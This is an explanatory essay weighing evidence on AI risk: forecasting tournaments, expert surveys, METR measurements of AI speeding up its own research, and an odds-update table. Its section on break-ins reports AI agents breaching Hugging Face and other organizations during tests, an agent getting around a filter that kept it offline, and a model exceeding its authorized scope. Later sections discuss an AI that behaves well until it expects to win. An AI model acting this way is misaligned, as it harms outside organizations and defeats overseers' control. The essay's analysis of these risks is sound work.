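| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

These are medians, so the rows don't have to add up. The 30% and 40% are close partly because they cover a longer period, and partly because they cover a wider list of outcomes. The medians for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 were 0.02% and 12%, a ratio of 600 to 1. For the wider list of outcomes by 2100, the ratio was less than 5 to 1. The groups therefore disagree much less about whether AI could go very badly than about whether it will kill everyone.

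The two groups also disagree about when, if ever, AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045. The median skeptic said 2450, and three of the 11 skeptics said never. The skeptics expected that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that people might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

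Several of these skeptics were still quite worried. One said that governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as they would to a 25% chance, because both were too high. Trump, by contrast, answered that he had no concerns about extinction.

### Who had been right by 2025

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI. The first three rows of this table are tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and the reading of long texts. The numbers are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

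| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030. The experts had given each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on the same advances in language models, so the true ratio may be closer to 3 to 1. This evidence also concerns only how fast AI improves, and an expert who is right about that can still be wrong about whether AI will kill anyone.

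Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. They expected cheaper hydrogen and far more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than the world had by 2024, so they didn't underestimate every kind of change.

Advocates of the continuity argument could take some comfort from the fact that individual forecasters did no better than simple rules predicting no change or a continuation of current trends. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change is bound to do well on such questions, but it will miss a rare event that does happen, just as Alexander's guard who ignores every noise will miss a break-in.

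In the accuracy check, the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were neither clearly more worried nor clearly less. Accuracy may still be useful for judging such risks, since 38 questions over three years may be too few to reveal a connection. But nobody can yet claim that the best forecasters side with the skeptics or with the alarmed.

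### What the experts said in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now surveys a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, as part of a three-year project announced in its *Introducing LEAP*. A 2025 round drew 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, according to FRI's *Wave 2* (2025). The experts included economists and think-tank researchers as well as computer scientists, so their answers aren't directly comparable with those of the tournament's AI experts.

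The gap between experts and superforecasters on when AGI will arrive has almost closed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. AGI here means an AI that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

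*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in May and June 2026 the panel's median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median member of the public 35%. The superforecasters were thus slightly more pessimistic than the experts about events of this size.

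For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, FRI asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid progress. In the slow world, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid world, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers:

| Chance of the catastrophe | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
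|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

On these numbers, much of the disagreement about risk could come from disagreement about how fast AI will progress. If the two worlds were the only possibilities, someone who gave rapid progress a 10% chance should put the risk by 2100 at 2.8%, and someone who gave it a 90% chance should put it at 9.2%, even if they agreed completely about how dangerous each world is. Even in the rapid world, however, the median expert is less worried than Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of a worse outcome, everyone dying within a decade, at more than 10%.

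### What time can settle

Some of these disagreements are about forecasts with deadlines. By the end of 2030, people will know whether AI progress was slow or rapid and whether evaluators found AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Economic growth above 15% is a sharper test with a later deadline. The median concerned participant gave it a 43% chance by 2070 and the median skeptic 2%, and every concerned participant gave it a higher chance than any skeptic did. Such growth would favor the concerned group's view of the economy by a likelihood ratio of more than 20 to 1, while its absence through 2070 would favor the skeptics' view by only 1.7 to 1, because the concerned group also thought it would probably not happen.

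Other disagreements have no such date because they are about how to reason before the evidence arrives. Many skeptics worked out what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and multiplied the probabilities. Many in the concerned group worked out what would have to go right for humanity to survive. Suppose there are five steps, each with a 50% chance of happening. The first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second a 97% chance. The arithmetic is the same, and the results differ only in whether survival or extinction is treated as the default.

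The choice of default is mostly a judgment about history. The skeptics relied on the fact that the world usually changes slowly and that people respond to dangers. The concerned group pointed to the large mammals that disappeared from most continents after humans arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. For the skeptics, it was that humans would die out after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it was that humans would go on living safely beside something smarter.

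The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people with the same priors can't disagree once each knows what the other has concluded. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the doubtful assumption is identical priors, and the participants here clearly didn't have them. Over eight weeks of discussion they heard many arguments but learned few new facts about AI, so most of them changed their views little.

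A single percentage can also make such a judgment look firmer than it is. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die that you know has a star on at least one side and at most four. The chance of rolling a star is somewhere between one in six and four in six, and that range reflects what you don't know about the die, not the randomness of the roll. If a skeptic at 0.12% and a worried person at 20% gave ranges instead, they might find that the ranges overlap, and they could then argue about which observations would narrow them.

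How much weight to give history can also be partly tested. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, and FRI could score its no-change rule on the AI questions alone. If the rule did badly on those questions and well on the rest, skeptics would have to explain why they still trust AI's past as a guide to its dangers when it is a poor guide to its abilities. If the rule did well on the AI questions, the concerned group would have to explain why they still expect a break from the past.

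## What 2025 and 2026 show so far

AI improved quickly in 2025 and 2026, but this settles little because both sides expected it. *AI 2027* described agents that would get steadily better at programming over those two years. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, never assumed it would stop improving. If each side gave the improvement a 90% chance, its likelihood ratio is 1, so the improvement favors neither side. An observation helps decide between them only if they gave it different odds.

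### Longer tasks and higher scores

The evaluation group METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model takes. These estimates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and its later updates:

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
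| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The 2025 figures predate a correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%, but the trend is still steep. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons are doubling every 3.5 months, or growing about tenfold a year, compared with doubling every seven months in METR's original trend. It warns that the faster pace may be temporary, or that AI may reach the top of these tests without becoming AGI.

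The measure has other limits. A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half of its 12-hour tasks, a failure rate few employers would accept from a person. Most of the tasks are also in programming, a skill AI companies work especially hard to improve in their models. Fox adds in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that tasks become more expensive to build and check as they get longer. METR considers its estimates unreliable above 16 hours, so since spring 2026 the chart has been a poor guide to whether progress is speeding up.

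The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare models even after older tests become too easy. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Growth in the index had already sped up in 2024, but there has been no explosion since then.

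In November an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). The hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed, is perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic later used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. This is evidence against the view that AI can only imitate people, but it is weaker evidence about what AI can do in diplomacy or war, where no computer can check the answer.

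In early December, American security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in breaking codes and computer security. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that the agencies and companies including Amazon, Apple and Google urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption. He adds that the situation isn't clear yet. If AI has weakened the encryption that protects banks and governments, it has gained some of the hacking ability in premise 1, regardless of the growth statistics.

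### Slow offices and fast laboratories

The continuity side predicted the pace of AI adoption well. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that rate, it would take almost five more years to reach half of firms, though this is only a rough guide because adoption often speeds up in the middle.

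Large firms are further along in using AI agents. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of them, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

A study of programmers suggests that the benefits lag because of bottlenecks. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. Writing code is only part of making a product, and customers have limited time for new ones.

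Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Both sides can cite this result. *AI 2027* had predicted turmoil in the job market for junior programmers by late 2026, but according to the paper's title, AI has not displaced workers widely. The gap is also far short of the 50% loss in an occupational category that would make deBoer lose his bet.

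Consumers have been selective about AI tools. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that OpenAI's checkout tool had underwhelming results in a trial with Walmart, but that about half of Walmart's app users have tried Walmart's own chatbot. The article also argues that institutions would need more than a decade to fully absorb AI even if it stopped improving today.

AI laboratories adopted it much faster. The average OpenAI researcher ran agents for the equivalent of half an eight-hour working day per day in May and 5.7 working days per day in October, an elevenfold increase in five months, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The median researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI a day, and the heaviest users about $23,000. These figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers,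 so they overstate its own costs.

The AI Futures Project argued in 2025 that the boldest users determine how quickly AI becomes dangerous. The figures fit both that argument and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about ordinary firms, because the two concern different groups of adopters.

### How much is AI speeding up its own development?

The two sides disagreed most clearly about whether AI would soon accelerate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that researchers were nowhere near building AI that could improve itself. In *AI 2027*, this self-improvement makes everything else happen so quickly.

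The companies' own figures are impressive but hard to interpret. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2021 to 2025. Anthropic also asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has audited these numbers, which Anthropic published days after filing to go public. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that eight times the code "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

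In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in this judgment because its most concrete tests no longer captured further improvement. The public version also sounded more certain than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

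METR then made its own estimate. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they studied internal data and the scores of unreleased models and conducted about 15 interviews. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, they concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

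The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included every developer's models, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise. Another is that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

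METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. In May, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd had suggested other explanations for Anthropic's sudden improvement that spring. The company might have been catching up after lagging on the index, or might have increased its training compute unusually fast. METR is confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the cause. Anthropic may still have been catching up, which would help explain why the figure for all developers is lower.

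Anthropic's employees describe a much bigger effect. Those using the best internal model said that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They may be exaggerating, but 12 and 2 don't have to contradict each other. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job takes

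0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.5

of its former time, so research goes only twice as fast.

METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this because its understanding had changed several times as it received more detail. If the pace of progress doubles once and stays there, ten years of progress at the old pace would take five. For an explosion like the one in *AI 2027*, the pace would have to keep increasing, and we can't tell from one doubling whether it will.

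Outsiders can't check most of this and have to rely on METR's word, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a sensible reason if the acceleration is real.

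METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they let it use their models for free. Mother Jones reports that one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and turned it down. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. None of this shows that the estimate is wrong. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* says team members disagreed on some points but still believed the pace had doubled.

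OpenAI's evidence is less dramatic. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction. A more detailed post on November 18, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported that between March and October the company's agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) repeats the company's warning that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate.

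AI agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Another researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

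OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index. That is only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch found for the industry. If Anthropic had doubled its pace while OpenAI barely sped up, Anthropic should have begun to pull ahead. But the new flagship models that both companies released in November scored the same on the index, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. Anthropic may have better models that it hasn't released, or it may have started from further behind.

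This evidence supports the alarmed side, but less strongly than that side's reaction suggests, because many of its own members hadn't expected acceleration this fast. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Kokotajlo had apparently given acceleration this fast only about a 4% chance. If a skeptic had given it 1%, the likelihood ratio would be 4 in favor of Kokotajlo's view, which is far from conclusive, and doubts about the hidden evidence should reduce it.

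### Break-ins, pauses and a withheld model

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test in supposedly separate environments. According to METR's investigation, they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible.

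Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On July 30 it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run for longer, according to its paper *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. But on September 20, an OpenAI agent in training got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, according to the Press Trust of India, announced a wider pause covering its most capable models.

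OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #188* that OpenAI did release a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol. About seven weeks after the Reuters report, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

Someone on the continuity side can read these events as ordinary accidents because the damage was limited, investigators found the causes, and both companies changed what they were doing. GPT-6.1 Astra is the most reassuring case because tests caught the problem before release. Making steamboats safer took an inspection law, whereas the AI companies paused within weeks without one.

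People alarmed about AI see loss of control arriving roughly when predicted. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack from the victim, Anthropic disclosed its break-ins months after they began, and what was learned in July didn't prevent the escape in September. The pauses lasted only weeks. In *AI 2027*, a company also catches its AI misbehaving and then carries on because a rival is close behind.

Both sides expected accidents, so the fact that some happened barely favors either side (a likelihood ratio near 1). How companies responded is more informative. The fictional committee voted to keep using Agent-4, but OpenAI withheld a finished flagship model in a highly competitive market. This is evidence against premise 4 (people fail to correct the system in time), though withholding one release for about two months is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping for good. The repeated escapes are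 evidence for the premise, because they suggest that fixing the cause of one accident doesn't prevent the next, even at a company that is trying hard.

### *AI 2027* and its authors' grades

Kokotajlo had a good forecasting record before he wrote *AI 2027*. In 2021 he published the forecast *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that someone who read the forecast in 2025 without checking the date might have taken it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the previous four years.

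By the end of 2025, the *AI 2027* scenario looked too fast. Kokotajlo said that things were going "somewhat slower" than it predicted, and the AI Futures Project's revised model put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The group's own review in February 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on quantitative measures had reached about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, Agent-4, which the scenario places 29 months after publication, would arrive after about 45 months, around the end of 2028.

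The authors graded their own work, but they had published predictions definite enough to grade, and they reported a result that embarrassed them. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project argued that the grade might be too harsh. When they wrote the scenario, the authors overestimated how much AI was helping programmers, because METR hadn't yet published an experiment in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. The later improvement therefore started from a lower level than they had assumed. This is a fair explanation of the grade, but the overestimate was itself a mistake, in the direction their critics would have predicted.

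The group's view changed sharply on November 10, five days after METR's report. They wrote that if METR is right, AI is speeding up research five months *ahead* of the scenario. All of them now expect that a "superhuman AI researcher", able to take over AI research, will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi quotes Eli Lifland, whose median for the superhuman researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland feared that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months.

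The February and November results can both be correct, because one is an average over many measures and the other covers only how much AI speeds up AI research. But the new forecast depends heavily on one report about one company, and most of the key evidence is secret. The forecasters call that report the biggest single influence on their change of mind. They had lengthened their timelines less than a year earlier, so an outsider has some reason to wait for the next measurement before accepting 2027.

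Zvi Mowshowitz, who is very worried about AI himself, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. He also mocks those who changed their minds only now, asking whether they are "this sensitive to the exact set of points" on Anthropic's graph. He thinks they should have listened to the companies months ago.

Others have gone further than the AI Futures Project. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, whom Wennerberg quotes, gave perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or unable to live normally within a year. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones calls such short deadlines an outlier and points out that the warnings come from a small circle of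 people. For example, Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR, who has issued a similar warning. These warnings mostly respond to the same report, so they aren't independent evidence.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It added that those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for acceleration.

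### What should change the odds

Each side can now write down how much particular events would change its views. The table gives rough estimates of these changes, with views on whether the continuity argument is right in the middle column and views on catastrophe in the last.

| Observation | Odds on the continuity view | Odds of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders publish full evidence that AI has doubled the pace of research at two or more companies | Fall by two-thirds | Rise by half |
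| A company credits AI with most of the main ideas behind a new flagship model | Fall by half | Rise by a third |
| The Epoch index is still rising by 14 to 16 points a year at the end of 2028 | Double | Fall by a fifth |
| No superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2027 | Rise by half | Fall by a tenth |
| Evaluators find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Fall by half | Rise by half |
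| Evaluators look for these abilities until 2030 and don't find them | Rise by a quarter | Fall by a fifth |
| American productivity grows by more than 4% a year for three years | Fall by four-fifths | Hardly change |
| A company finds that its agents escaped and ran loose for a month with all its usual safeguards on | Fall by a third | Double |
| Companies run far more agents for two years without another break-in, while outside evaluators watch | Rise by half | Fall by a third |
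| A leading company withholds its best model for six months while a rival is ahead | Hardly change | Fall by a third |

The two rows about self-copying AI use the forecasts of a typical skeptic and a typical worried participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's project. The other sizes are judgments, and a reader who disagrees with one should replace it before the event happens.

Suppose a company finds that its agents have been running outside its control for a month. Someone who had put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, should double the odds to 2 to 9, which is about 18%. Someone who had put it at 0.1% should go up to about 0.2%. Both would be responding correctly, but the gap between their estimates would grow from about 10 percentage points to about 18.

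The changes are small even though the events sound decisive. If the superhuman researcher hasn't arrived by January 2028, the AI Futures Project will have missed its new forecast. But someone who gave that forecast a 60% chance already saw a 40% chance of a miss, and many people who fear catastrophe expect it later. Several rows could also come true for the same reason, such as one very capable new model, and then multiplying all the changes together would be wrong.

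Faster productivity growth hardly changes the last column, because it would reveal little about whether anyone can control the most capable AI.

### Catastrophes without a warning

Every row of the table could look reassuring until it was too late to prevent some catastrophes, such as a takeover by an AI that behaves well until it expects to win. In such a case, two quiet years would be about as likely with a dangerous system as with a safe one, so they should change the odds of catastrophe much less than they appear to in the table.

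Research could also speed up inside a company before the public sees the results. The models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased, and one of them finished training only in September or October. If research there ran ten times as fast as before, a three-month delay before release would hide progress that used to take two and a half years. More openness would help. Anthropic has promised six METR employees access much like that of its own staff, though METR could write about only what Anthropic allowed. OpenAI wants companies to track and publish signs that AI is improving itself.

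If someone used AI to create a pandemic, there might be no smaller incident of the same kind before it. Evaluators can test whether a model would help make a virus, but they can't observe the plans of a person who already has what he needs to make one.

People might also lose control gradually. Companies and governments could hand decisions to AI one at a time, each for a good reason, without an agent ever having to break into anything. This would look like ordinary diffusion in adoption statistics, so some readers of the table might become more confident just as people were losing the ability to change course.

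Someone who fears one of these scenarios has to argue for it from its premises, because the record isn't yet evidence for or against it. A year without incidents also isn't a sign that AI systems are hiding something, since harmless systems would cause no incidents either.
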